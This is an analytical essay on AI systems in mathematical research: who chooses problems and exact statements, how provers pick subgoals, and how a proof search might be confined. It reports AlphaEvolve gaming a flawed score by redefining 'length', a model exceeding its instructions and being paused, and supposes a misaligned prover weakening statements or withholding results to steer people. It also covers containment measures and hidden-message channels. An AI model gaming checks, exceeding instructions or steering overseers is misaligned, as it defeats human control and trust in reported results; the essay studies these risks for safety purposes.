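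The same software can leave different levels of choice to people depending on how they run it. For a test on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, its developers removed the opening conversation and gave it the single fixed goal of solving the problem, so people chose both the problem and its wording. In this mode the system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the Gemini model it was built on. Newer systems have done much better. The result shows that the agents could do strong work without helping to write the question. The test can't measure how much the conversation helps in ordinary research, because FrontierMath problems are already fully stated.

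Zheng and colleagues also admit that letting the system work alone for hours means giving up some control. When it runs into an unexpected difficulty, it is far worse than a mathematician at judging what to do next.

### Goals that form during use

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied how mathematicians decide what they want from AlphaEvolve. They gave 11 senior mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe access to a new interface for three months. After a 45-minute introduction, each participant worked on problems of their own choice. Together they created more than 2,300 experiments. The team interviewed participants after three or four weeks. Two researchers independently looked for patterns in the interviews and messages, and compared the patterns with records of the experiments.

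An AlphaEvolve experiment needs a problem statement, a first program to improve, and an evaluation function that scores each new program. In this interface, an AI assistant drafts all three from a short description. Most participants began with a rough description and expected to correct the result. One "deliberately didn't spend too long" thinking about the goal, because seeing what the assistant guessed seemed easier. Bäuerle and colleagues use the term "intentmaking" for finding out what one wants by using the system.

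The evaluation function matters most here because it defines success for the search. One participant had a problem about covering points with as few hyperplanes as possible (a hyperplane is the equivalent of a plane in a space of any dimension). A program that nearly covered the points with five hyperplanes scored no better than one that clearly needed six, so the scores didn't show whether the search was getting closer. The participant and a member of the DeepMind team discussed giving partial credit, but the participant warned that getting 99 per cent of the way could be very different from solving the problem. Partial credit makes a search easier to run, but it can direct the search towards a different problem.

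AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function during a run, but it can exploit mistakes in it. In one experiment it created a new type of list and redefined "length", which improved its score without solving anything. Participants handled such exploits by watching the results, stopping the run, correcting the setup and starting again. They therefore still decided when to stop, and they revised the question between runs in response to what AlphaEvolve had done.

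Each run has a fixed statement and test, and only a person can change them before the next run. This lets people keep control of the exact statement even while the goal is still developing. People also need to know that they can make these changes. One participant found out only the day before being interviewed that users could edit the setup by hand.

The study shows that goals change during use, but not how much the tool caused the changes. Nobody compared the assistant's drafts with goals that mathematicians wrote alone, and staff from Google DeepMind, which built the tool and ran the study, helped participants with their problems. A better test would give some mathematicians a draft and others a blank form, then compare the questions they end up with. Participants also had no strict limits on computing costs, so people with less money might think longer before starting a run.

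### Topics that the machine proposes

A team mostly at Peking University used GPT-5.1 at an even earlier stage, to help find a topic. Li, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *A Human-AI Collaborative Workflow for Mathematical Discovery*, separate their work into three modes:

1. In topic conceptualization, people bring a rough idea. The model suggests objects to study, assumptions and questions, and the team ranks the surviving questions by novelty and how feasible they look.
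2. In fixed-target proving, people state the goal. The model looks for a proof and for a counterexample.
3. In open-ended discovery, people fix the setting and the assumptions. The model suggests what might follow from them, and people decide which suggestions to test and prove.

Only fixed-target proving leaves the choice of both the problem and its exact statement to people. In the other two modes, the model suggests what the question should be.

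The team began with the idea of combining quantum algorithms with optimization on curved spaces. After several rounds with language models, they settled on Grover's algorithm, a quantum method that finds a marked item among N possibilities in about √N steps, and on a method that climbs towards the best point of a curved space by following the slope. They say that people controlled the mathematical specification, meaning the objects, the assumptions, the allowed operations and the standards for accepting a result. People decided what to accept, but some of their options came from a model.

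The model also affected the final theorem. In the team's first result, the number of steps grows like 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error. The team asked for a sharper bound, and the model suggested the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, under which the slope can be small only near the best value. The new bound grows like log(1/ε). If ε is 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 and log(1/ε) is about 4.6. The two theorems measure error differently, and the new one assumes that the search starts and stays in a region where the inequality holds. People checked the argument, rejected approaches that failed, and decided when the theorem was good enough to keep.

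Li and colleagues published many of their prompts and the model's replies, so readers can trace where several of the ideas came from. They say nobody has tested the workflow beyond the cases they documented.

### Why labels for autonomy don't settle the question

A project can be called autonomous even if people chose the problem. Feng and colleagues sort AI-assisted papers into "primarily human", "human-AI collaboration" and "essentially autonomous". They put a paper on eigenweights, a family of constants from number theory, in the autonomous group because people contributed only to the writing, "aside from posing the original questions". The project began when a Gemini model solved a special case that people had posed on an internal benchmark, which encouraged the researchers to ask Aletheia for the general answer.

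In the example of collaboration, Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo chose a problem about independent sets (sets of points in a network with no two directly connected). Aletheia gave them a high-level strategy and they worked out the rigorous proof, which is an unusual way to divide the work. People therefore did more of the mathematics than in the other paper, but Aletheia also had more influence over how they spent their time.

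People changed the plan midway through a recent proof of the most informative Boolean function conjecture. The conjecture concerns how much a yes-or-no function of random bits can reveal about noisy copies of those bits. Researchers at Google led the work with AI, and a team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong joined them after counterexamples exposed a limit in a proposed generalization. According to *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026), the Hong Kong team then supplied a function that reduced the conjecture to an optimization problem with 14 variables. People therefore chose the most important subgoal. The original conjecture also set a clear stopping point, a complete proof that Lean accepted.

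Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, use a more detailed scale, from 0 for no AI to 4 for an agent that works alone for hours or days. At level 3, the researcher assigns each task and the agent never sets the direction. At level 4, the researcher provides a question and an outline, and the agent writes a detailed plan for approval, then keeps refining and expanding it while the researcher checks in occasionally. Their longest session ran for more than 20 hours, and they warn that an agent may follow a bad direction for too long.

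Zimmer and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all describe people as directing the research, but each of their systems can help decide what the research is about. Sharing that decision with AI may be a good way to do mathematics, but the safety case for having people choose the problems only partly applies to it.

### A checklist for judging a system

The best evidence about a system is the record of a real project, including the drafts and abandoned attempts. These questions show which levels people held:

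1. Where did the topic come from? If the machine supplied a list of topics, it shared the research programme, even if a person made the final choice.
2. Who wrote the first precise version of the question? If the machine wrote it and a person approved it, they shared the exact statement. It helps to check whether the person ever rejected a draft.
3. Who wrote the test for success? Someone who controls an evaluation function or a formal statement controls what the machine is trying to do.
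4. Can the machine change the statement during a run? If it can do so without asking, people don't hold that level, even if every change so far has been sensible.
5. Can it start work on a new lemma or variant without permission? If so, it holds the subgoals, which is normal for a strong prover.
6. What comes back to the user? A proof of the original statement gives the machine less influence than a report full of other discoveries and suggestions.
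7. Who decides to stop, and what do they know when they decide? A person who sees only the machine's own summary depends on it for that decision.
8. Who suggests the next problem? If the machine does, people may hold the problem within each run while the machine gradually takes over the research programme.

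## Choosing a problem and stating it exactly

To keep the choice of problem with people, someone has to find a problem and then write it down so that the prover answers the question they meant. Mathematicians can ask a question from their own research, an editorial board can review questions that mathematicians propose, or somebody can run a list sweep, in which the prover works through an existing catalogue. These approaches differ mainly in how much a person knows about each problem before the prover starts.

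### A mathematician's own question

In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA gave ChatGPT an optimization problem that he had tried to solve a few times himself. It concerns Yurii Nesterov's 1983 method for finding the lowest point of a function. Each step depends partly on the earlier steps, so the search picks up speed as it goes downhill. Nobody had proved that it always settles at the lowest point instead of swinging back and forth around it. Ryu told Quanta Magazine that this wasn't the most important problem, but that he knew 10 people who would very much appreciate a solution.

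ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs that contained useful steps, and he fed the correct parts back in. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof for a simplified version of Nesterov's method. A few days later, he had one for the method itself.

Ryu knew what the problem meant and who cared about it, and he could tell when a proof was wrong. A misstatement is unlikely to go unnoticed when the person who asked the question also checks every attempted answer. But this checking takes a lot of an expert's time on each problem.

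Mathematicians who choose their own question may not get an answer to it. Jordan Ellenberg and four other mathematicians wanted to find the largest possible d-invariant, a number that measures the complexity of the set of rearrangements lying between two given rearrangements. A colleague at DeepMind ran AlphaEvolve on the problem overnight. When the mathematicians studied the program it had written, they found that some of these sets form higher-dimensional cubes, which none of them had asked about. AlphaEvolve didn't suggest this new topic, but its output led to it because the mathematicians recognised something interesting there.

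### Problems reviewed by an editorial board

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a list of unsolved problems called FrontierMath: Open Problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, reviews them for notability. To be listed, a problem also needs a computer program that can check a proposed solution.

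The board uses four levels of notability. At the lowest, "moderately interesting", somebody must have posed the problem at least 10 years ago and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. The next two are "solid result" and "major advance". The highest level, "breakthrough", is for a result that the typical mathematician would want to know about even outside their area. If a problem could fit more than one level, Epoch tends to choose the lower.

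For a pilot version with 14 problems, contributors also guessed how long the mathematician best placed to solve each problem would have to work full time to have a 50% chance of solving it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and the mathematicians warned that these guesses might be no better than noise. Judgments of notability are probably more reliable, since people know more about what their colleagues find interesting than about how hard an unsolved problem is.

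The requirement for a checking program favors problems that ask for a concrete object. One problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose Galois group, which describes the symmetries among its roots, is a particular group called M₂₃. Mathematicians believe that such a polynomial exists, but no known search could find it. A computer can quickly check any proposed polynomial. Such problems are common in combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch acknowledges that its list leans towards those fields. A problem whose solution would be a new theory has little chance of being included.

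Most of these programs can confirm that an object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of its problems have no solution that its programs could accept, so any prover will fail on those. The programs can also be faulty. Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

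Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoid these difficulties by stating each conjecture in Lean and accepting a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. This allows general claims as well as concrete objects, but people must be able to state the conjecture using Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. The Lean statements written so far are also concentrated in certain fields. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 statements, maintained by Google DeepMind, of which more than half are in number theory and combinatorics and only 180 are in algebraic geometry. This is partly because contributors like famous conjectures and Erdős problems, and partly because Mathlib covers some subjects better than others. Requiring a mechanical check therefore narrows the choice of problem before any AI is involved.

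Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* from 652 open problems. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He calls the choice very personal, and seven of the problems concern a favourite topic of his, Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. A board would reduce this kind of bias, but Bloom's is at least human and openly stated, so other mathematicians can allow for it.

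### A sweep over the Erdős problems

Bloom also runs the catalogue that most list sweeps use. He started it in 2023 as a list for himself, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Erdős had scattered his problems over more than a thousand papers and sometimes stated them unclearly, so Bloom collected them and worked out the most sensible version of each.

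Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", a job he called tedious and thankless for people. He added that their successes are scattered among many failures that nobody reports. The DeepMind study of 700 Erdős problems is valuable partly because it did report the failures.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia on every problem they took from those listed as open in Bloom's catalogue. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it, and all three use Gemini. People then examined the solutions that the checker had passed.

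| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems that Aletheia worked on | 700 |
| Answers that the AI checker passed | 212 |
| Answers left after people's first check | 27 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Those with a solution already in the literature | 8 |
| Those that seemed new | 5 |

The team could not clearly grade 12 of the 212 answers. Of the other 200, 137 were mathematically flawed and 50 answered an unintended reading of the problem. The AI checker had passed all 187 of these useless answers, and people had to find them.

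Feng and colleagues reduced their count of new solutions from six to five in February, when they reclassified problem 935 as an independent rediscovery. By March they had also excluded a problem nearly identical to one on a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, which left four. They rated three of these as having negligible novelty and the other as having minor novelty.

In five of the eight cases with a known solution, Aletheia itself had found the solution in the literature. One of these was problem 333. On Christmas Day 2025, two hobbyists announced that GPT-5.2 had solved it. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that a 1977 paper by Erdős had already settled it.

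A catalogue's "open" label means only that its editor doesn't know of a solution, so choosing a problem should include a literature search, which AI can help with. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 found published solutions to 10 Erdős problems not previously marked as solved. This is a fairly safe use of a language model, because a person can read the paper it finds.

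### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Problem 75 shows how a misstatement can get past several competent people. The chromatic number of a graph is the fewest colours its dots need so that no two joined dots share a colour. The problem is to find a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, in which every large finite part contains many dots with no lines between them.

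Aletheia gave a correct solution based on a theorem from 2020. Another internal model answered a stronger version, with a gap that people repaired, and its argument was essentially the same as one in a 1982 paper. The team tried to work out from the model's logs whether it had rediscovered the argument or copied it. Outside experts then told the team that the problem was misstated, because it lacked the condition that the graph have exactly ℵ₁ vertices. Bloom had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out that condition, though Erdős had included it in two other papers.

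A proof assistant would not have caught this, because a faithful Lean version of the 1995 question would have had the same fault. A formal statement does help with the 50 unintended readings. Aletheia worked in ordinary English, so it could settle on an easy reading during the search, whereas a Lean statement gives a prover only one reading. Somebody still has to choose that reading when writing the statement. When a problem in *FrontierMath Erdős* had several possible readings, Bloom chose the one that best captured the problem's spirit, which was usually the hardest.

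Formal statements did not remove the ambiguity from a second DeepMind sweep, announced in May 2026. The system tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements come from seven problems, only four of which are unambiguously solved. Problem 741, for example, uses the word "density", meaning the share of the whole numbers that a set contains, which can be defined precisely in several ways. The system disproved the problem under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

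Misstatements cause more trouble in a sweep than their share of the list suggests, because they often make a problem easier. Suppose a list has 1,000 hard problems, and 30 of the formal statements are much weaker than intended. If a prover solves 1 per cent of the 970 good statements and half of the weak ones, it returns about 10 results that answer the intended question and 15 that don't. The misstated problems are then 3 per cent of the list but about 60 per cent of the results. Problems wrongly marked as open have a similar effect, since a solution that already exists is easier to find than a new one.

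### Catching a misstatement

People have corrected 291 misstatements in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, which fall into three kinds that different checks catch. In 252, the original question was clear and the mistake came from translating it. Another 23 came from conventions that the original text left unstated, such as a claim being meant only for sufficiently large numbers. The remaining 16 were errors in the original text.

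The quickest check is to test a trivial case. One contributor needed to define a polynomial whose coefficients are all odd, and wrote that the coefficient of xⁱ must be odd for every i. In Lean, every polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any claim about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would then be true simply because there are none, and the kernel would accept a short proof. Asking Lean to confirm that x + 1 meets the definition reveals the mistake. The correction was to consider only powers up to the degree.

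A second formalizer can translate the same question without seeing the first version, and a proof assistant can then check a proof that the two versions are equivalent. If one person had used the faulty definition and the other the corrected one, x + 1 would again show the difference. Agreement is weaker evidence when both people start from the same faulty text. Two careful translations of problem 75 from the 1995 paper would probably have agreed, and both would have been wrong.

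It also helps to prove consequences that ought to follow. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians conjecture that one of size 4k exists for every positive whole number k, and know this is true up to k = 166. A formal version of the conjecture should include some of the known cases as separate statements. If a prover disproves the case k = 10, the definition is wrong, and the mistake is found before anyone spends money on the open case k = 167.

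More than a third of *Formal Conjectures* consists of tests like these and basic facts about its definitions. The project also runs AlphaProof, a DeepMind prover, on the open conjectures and their negations. When people inspect what AlphaProof proves, they mostly find misstatements. An unexpectedly easy proof of a famous conjecture is therefore a reason to reread the statement, although a prover may occasionally find an easy proof that everyone missed.

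These checks still miss errors. People who know both Lean and the subject review every contribution to the collection, but a later audit of 100 statements, mostly known results and tests, found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these differed slightly in meaning but were no easier to prove than intended, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were too weak. The weak statements are the most dangerous for someone using a prover, because a certified proof of one can look like a success, while an impossible statement mostly wastes computing time.

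For a problem that matters, someone who knows the subject should read the final statement, including every definition it uses, before the search and again if the prover succeeds. The second reading is worthwhile because the proof can expose a mistake in the statement. If the proof never uses a condition that everyone thought was essential, the statement may be wrong.

### Whether a list sweep is human choice

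Whether a list sweep counts as human problem selection depends on what the selection is for. A sweep can work well if the purpose is to limit what the machine works on. Aletheia, for example, could not add a problem to Bloom's catalogue. If a prover works only on entries from a catalogue of harmless questions, it can do little damage by choosing among them.

A sweep is a poor way for people to decide which mathematics gets done. Nobody had picked the four problems for which Aletheia found new solutions as the most valuable of the 700. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. Bloom has similarly objected to using his whole catalogue to measure AI progress, because many of the problems that AI solved were forgotten and needed only small changes to well-known techniques, though there are exceptions such as the unit distance problem.

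A sweep also gives a prover with bad aims more ways to influence people by withholding results. A prover that can solve one assigned problem can only return the proof or withhold it, while one that can solve 20 problems on a list can choose from 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of results to return. It could use that choice to send a message or to draw people towards one topic. There is no evidence that Aletheia did anything like this.

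The people running a sweep can keep more of the choice of problems by making the list shorter and better. Bloom had decided in advance that a solution to any of his 68 conjectures would be worth having, so any result a prover found would be one that a person wanted. A good test of a list is whether its editor would be happy if only a handful of its problems were solved, whichever they were. Few people would be happy with that outcome for the 700 problems in the Gemini study.

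People should also decide how much effort the prover spends on each problem. In the main test for *FrontierMath Erdős*, each model got one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while four other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom reported the result for the whole list, so readers can see the failures too. If an AI instead divides a shared budget among the problems, it decides which ones get a serious attempt.

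### When an AI ranks or translates the problems

Suppose a laboratory asks an AI to rank Bloom's 652 open problems and gives the top 20 to a prover. People wrote the catalogue and may approve the 20, but the AI still shares in the choice of problem, because nobody is likely to look at the 632 it ranked lower.

Ranking problems also requires abilities that a strictly inert prover doesn't need. Ranking them by how interesting they are requires a model of people, and ranking them by how likely the prover is to solve them requires a model of the prover, which is a self-model if the same system does both jobs. A fixed rule, such as taking the oldest problems first, needs neither model but will often produce a worse list. If a laboratory uses an AI ranking, it can mix the top 20 problems with 20 drawn at random and ask mathematicians to judge all 40 without knowing which are which. This would show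 whether the ranking finds better problems than random selection, but not whether the AI deliberately left out a topic.

AI is already commonly used to translate conjectures into Lean. Most of the recent submissions to *Formal Conjectures* were prepared with AI tools, and reviewers use language models to compare the Lean statements with the original text. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, an automatic system translated 18 of the 68 conjectures, and Bloom reviewed each translation. This leaves the final decision with a person who knows what the question means. The review is much weaker if the reviewer can read the English description but not the Lean.

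It is also risky to let one model translate a question, review the translation and search for the proof. The same misunderstanding can affect all three stages, as probably happened when Aletheia's checker passed 50 answers that addressed unintended readings of the questions. A model with bad aims could deliberately translate a famous conjecture into a weaker statement and prove that instead. The kernel would accept the proof, so only a person reading the statement could catch the change. That is usually manageable, because a statement and its definitions tend to be far shorter than the proof.

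Training can encourage the same problem without any bad aims. If developers reward a translation system whenever the prover succeeds, they reward it for making statements easier to prove, even by mistake. It would be safer to reward the system when its translation passes tests that people wrote beforehand, regardless of whether anyone later proves the translated statement.

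## Confining the search to the stated problem

When people write the exact statement, they settle what counts as an answer but not how the prover searches for one. The prover can't try everything. In a deliberately silly example from Barkeshli and colleagues, it starts with k propositions, joins every pair with "and", and keeps repeating this with the results. The number of propositions grows roughly like k, k², k⁴, k⁸, so ten propositions become about 100 million after three rounds, and none of the new ones is useful.

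A strong prover has to choose what to work on, which is why Yudkowsky describes proof search as full of goals. These choices matter for safety if making them well requires a model of humans, or if the prover can work on something other than the stated problem.

### How AlphaProof practises on variants

AlphaProof and a geometry system together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that Google DeepMind (2024) described as the level of a silver medallist. The company published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

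AlphaProof first trains on about 80 million formal problems, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*. Writing that many in Lean by hand would take far too long, so software translated them from ordinary mathematical language. A second kind of training, called test-time reinforcement learning, begins only when somebody submits a difficult target:

1. AlphaProof generates a large set of variants of the target.
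2. The variants and the target together become the training material for this one problem.
3. AlphaProof attempts them, Lean checks the attempts, and the network learns from the results.
4. The loop continues, sometimes for several days.

In a post on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2024) passed on examples of variants from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. AlphaProof might try the same claim for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. As a toy example, suppose the target is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. One variant covers only n below 100, which a computer can prove by checking each case. Another claims only that n³ − n is divisible by 3. Proving divisibility by 3 gives half of what the target needs, but proving the claim for n below 100 is little more than practice for the system.

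A person who submits one statement may therefore set AlphaProof to work on many others that nobody has read. Only a proof of the original statement, checked by Lean, still counts as success. People still choose the exact statement to prove, while AlphaProof chooses the subgoals.

The extra training leaves behind a network specialised in one problem. If operators keep using that network, the run affects later runs. To keep runs separate, they can start each one from the general network or skip this kind of training. In the tests for *Formal Conjectures*, AlphaProof searched for proofs without the extra training, with a limit of either 1,000 or 16,000 simulations per problem (a simulation explores one path through the tree of possible proof steps). An attempt took about 3 minutes of one chip's time at the lower limit and 48 minutes at the higher one.

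### A conjecturer paired with a prover

Some systems invent their own practice problems during training, before any user has submitted a statement. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained a single language model to act as both a conjecturer, which writes new statements, and a prover, which tries to prove them. They wanted to overcome a shortage of correct proofs to learn from. A prover that trains on a fixed list of theorems soon proves the ones within its reach, and nearly all its later attempts fail. At one point in their experiments, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the list's unproved statements were correct. By contrast, the prover succeeded on at least 47 per cent of the conjecturer's statements.

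In each round, the conjecturer receives a theorem with its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. The prover makes 32 attempts at each new conjecture and at each unproved statement on the list. A proof assistant checks the attempts, and a program then selects the conjectures that will train the conjecturer:

- The prover must have succeeded at least once, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. With 32 attempts, that means between one and eight successes.
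- The proof must use the lemma, which keeps the conjecture related to the original theorem.
- The program divides the length of the shortest proof by the length of the statement and discards the lowest fifth. This removes long, complicated statements with short proofs.
- It gives the remaining conjectures different weights, so that their topics resemble those of the unproved statements on the list.

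For example, the conjecturer started from the fact that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1. It produced the claim that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every positive integer n, which is harder to prove but can be proved with the same technique.

After 48 rounds, the system had written 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It had proved 28.5 per cent of the list, LeanWorkbook, which has about 89,000 statements. The best earlier result was 13.2 per cent. Many of the other statements cannot be proved, often because the original text left out a condition. Dong and Ma checked a small sample by hand and estimate that the highest possible score is between 38.7 and 68.5 per cent.

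A conjecturer can keep finding difficult statements without finding better ones. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to cluster around a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) describe a related tendency to produce artificially complicated statements, such as longer and longer arithmetic problems.

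Chen and Li treat theorems as nodes in a graph and connect two theorems if every prover of a given kind would do about equally well on both. Their simplest conjecturer moves at random from a theorem to one of its neighbours. If the graph is well enough connected, and training generalises in the way they assume, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. But those theorems may still be concentrated in a small part of the graph. If one prover can prove six theorems in a single cluster and another can prove six spread across two clusters, the second has more new theorems within one step of those it can already prove. Chen and Li therefore design a better conjecturer that chooses neighbours to increase the number of new theorems within one step.

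*CompassPlay* (2026) uses separate models for the conjecturer and the prover, and introduces a different reward for the conjecturer. It works out how training on a new problem would change the prover, and compares this with the change from training on a verified proof of a theorem people want proved. The closer the two changes are in direction, the higher the conjecturer's reward. This ties the practice problems more directly to a human-chosen goal than rewarding difficulty alone would.

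### How AlphaEvolve searches through programs

AlphaEvolve mostly looks for mathematical objects and leaves proofs to other systems. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems, most of which ask how large or small some quantity can be. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several.

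They explain the method with the problem of finding a graph with 50 dots and as many lines as possible, but no triangles and no cycles of length four. A traditional search starts with a random graph and adds or removes one line at a time, keeping the changes that raise a score. The score is the number of lines, minus a penalty for any triangles or four-cycles. AlphaEvolve makes its changes to a program instead:

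1. A person supplies the evaluation function and a simple first program.
2. A language model rewrites some of the best programs so far.
3. The evaluation function runs each new program and gives it a score.
4. The programs with the highest scores form the basis of the next generation.

For most of the problems, each program is itself a search method. It has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best graph so far, and it receives the score of the best graph it finds. A single call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of graphs.

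People can guide the search without approving its steps. In one problem, the goal was to find small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite space that meet a condition about lines. AlphaEvolve first found only sets much larger than the best known ones. Georgiev and colleagues then told it what size was possible, but not how to reach that size, and it found sets that small. They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

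The choices AlphaEvolve makes during a search are riskier than a Lean prover's in one respect. Its candidates are programs, up to hundreds of lines long, that can do whatever the computer running them allows. A Lean prover's variants of a theorem are only statements, and it needs only a proof assistant to test them.

### Whether these choices need a human model

There is a fairly strong case that choosing subgoals doesn't require a model of humans. STP's program scores a conjecture mainly by how often the prover succeeds, and AlphaEvolve's evaluation function gives each candidate a numerical score. A lemma is useful if it helps to finish the proof, even if mathematicians find it ugly. Chen and Li's simplest conjecturer picks a neighbouring theorem at random, so it needs no information about what people want. It is a theoretical construction, though, and it assumes that listing a theorem's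 neighbours takes little computation.

Barkeshli and colleagues ask, without assuming that it is possible, whether purely mathematical conditions could pick out human mathematics from all the statements that have proofs. They think mathematics has probably developed somewhat like life on Earth, where natural laws limited what could happen but chance events also mattered. If so, a system has to learn some of this history to choose problems well for people, but not to choose lemmas for a given target.

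Human preferences still influence training. STP gives more weight to conjectures that resemble a human-written list, and discarding long statements with short proofs is a crude formula for taste. But people set both rules before training starts, and nobody reads the conjectures and rewards the ones they like. The audit problem that Kumar and Garrabrant describe doesn't arise in the same way, since the conjecturer isn't rewarded for predicting what people will approve of.

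A self-model is harder to rule out. STP rewards its conjecturer for writing statements that its prover can only just prove, and the same network plays both roles. Training therefore encourages the network to represent the limits of its own ability, at least roughly. This strictly breaks the first condition for strategic inertness, but the breach seems minor because information about which inequalities are difficult is very different from information about whether the network is being tested. Using separate networks, as in *CompassPlay*, would avoid the breach, although the conjecturer would still learn about the prover.

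Dong and Ma started from existing language models, and AlphaEvolve uses general ones to rewrite its programs, so either system may contain a model of people anyway. A cautious user can choose the smallest model that works. On one fairly simple problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a powerful model with one whose price was about 15 times lower for input and 30 times lower for output. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, but it was the most economical way to beat the best published result, for a few dollars. But on the Nikodym problem, it could not find the most elaborate constructions. Small models probably contain less information about both people and mathematics, so using one may make the search somewhat safer but less able to reach the hardest results.

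### Narrow provers and a general-purpose model

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart if you place n points in the plane. Four points can form five such pairs, if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large n the greatest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and the model showed that it grows faster than that.

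According to MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described the model as general-purpose and not specialised in mathematics, and prominent mathematicians verified the proof. The choices such a model makes during a search are much less limited than STP's. One can list every kind of output that STP's two roles produce, but a general-purpose model with tools can write programs, take notes, look for papers and do many things unrelated to the problem.

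OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company later paused internal use of the same model after it acted outside its instructions, and has since restored limited access.

This is direct evidence that giving this model a human-set task did not keep it within its instructions. Having a person choose the problem has therefore already failed once as the only safeguard, with a model capable of important mathematics. This doesn't show that the model had lasting aims of its own, since a model can also exceed its instructions by pursuing the user's task too far.

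The pause is weaker evidence about mathematics. The only task OpenAI named was a benchmark for training a small language model, so the report doesn't show the model straying from a mathematical problem. The report also reveals very little about narrow provers such as AlphaProof and STP. They differ from this model in their training and in the actions they can take, so a failure in one kind of system may not occur in the other.

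Users can try to make a general-purpose model behave more like a narrow prover by giving it detailed instructions. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, says he starts with a picture of the project and the methods he wants, then tells the AI to read certain papers, follow a certain approach and fill in the details. This leaves much of the choice of subgoals to him and may well improve the mathematics, but it works as a safety measure only as long as the model follows the instructions.

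Narrow provers are also easier for outsiders to examine. *NanoProof* (2026) presents one whose creators have released the tools to reproduce it. They trained it on openly available data, including 92,927 proof trees from Mathlib. With 16 attempts per problem, it proved 50.8 per cent of a standard test set of high-school-level problems, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. Its performance is far below the level of the unit distance proof, but an auditor can check its training data and repeat the training, which provides the kind of evidence the safety case needs.

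### Conditions for a confined search

A confined search needs four conditions: no network access, a fixed output format, a fixed budget and an independent checker. People must enforce these from outside the prover, because it can fail to follow a limit that exists only in a prompt. The table shows how a laboratory might set up a run on the smallest open case of the Hadamard conjecture, which is whether a Hadamard matrix of size 668 exists.

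| Setting | Choice for this run |
|---|---|
| Statement | A Lean file, written and reread by people, claiming that a Hadamard matrix of size 668 exists |
| Network | No outside connection; operators copy Lean and Mathlib to the machines beforehand |
| Output | One Lean proof of the statement or its negation, or nothing |
| Budget | 72 hours and $300 of computing, including any training on variants |
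| Checker | Two separate checking programs on another machine, which holds its own copy of the statement |
| After the run | Operators restore the original network and keep the logs for auditors |

A Lean prover loses almost nothing when it is cut off from the network, since it needs only the statement, the library and the proof assistant. AlphaEvolve also needs a language model, which operators would have to run on the same isolated machines. A general-purpose model can no longer search the literature. A person can partly make up for this by finding papers first, perhaps with a different AI system, and copying them to the isolated machines. This takes some work, but the person then knows exactly what the model was given.

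The output format limits what the prover can pass to people. *Formal Conjectures* requires each system to submit only a complete Lean proof, which excludes suggestions for further work and byproducts like the one from Claude's failed Riemann run. Lean files can still contain comments and descriptive lemma names, but a simple program can delete the comments and replace the names with numbers before anyone reads the proof. That makes the proof harder to understand, so a laboratory that wants the explanation as well as the result has to decide whether to keep the comments and names.

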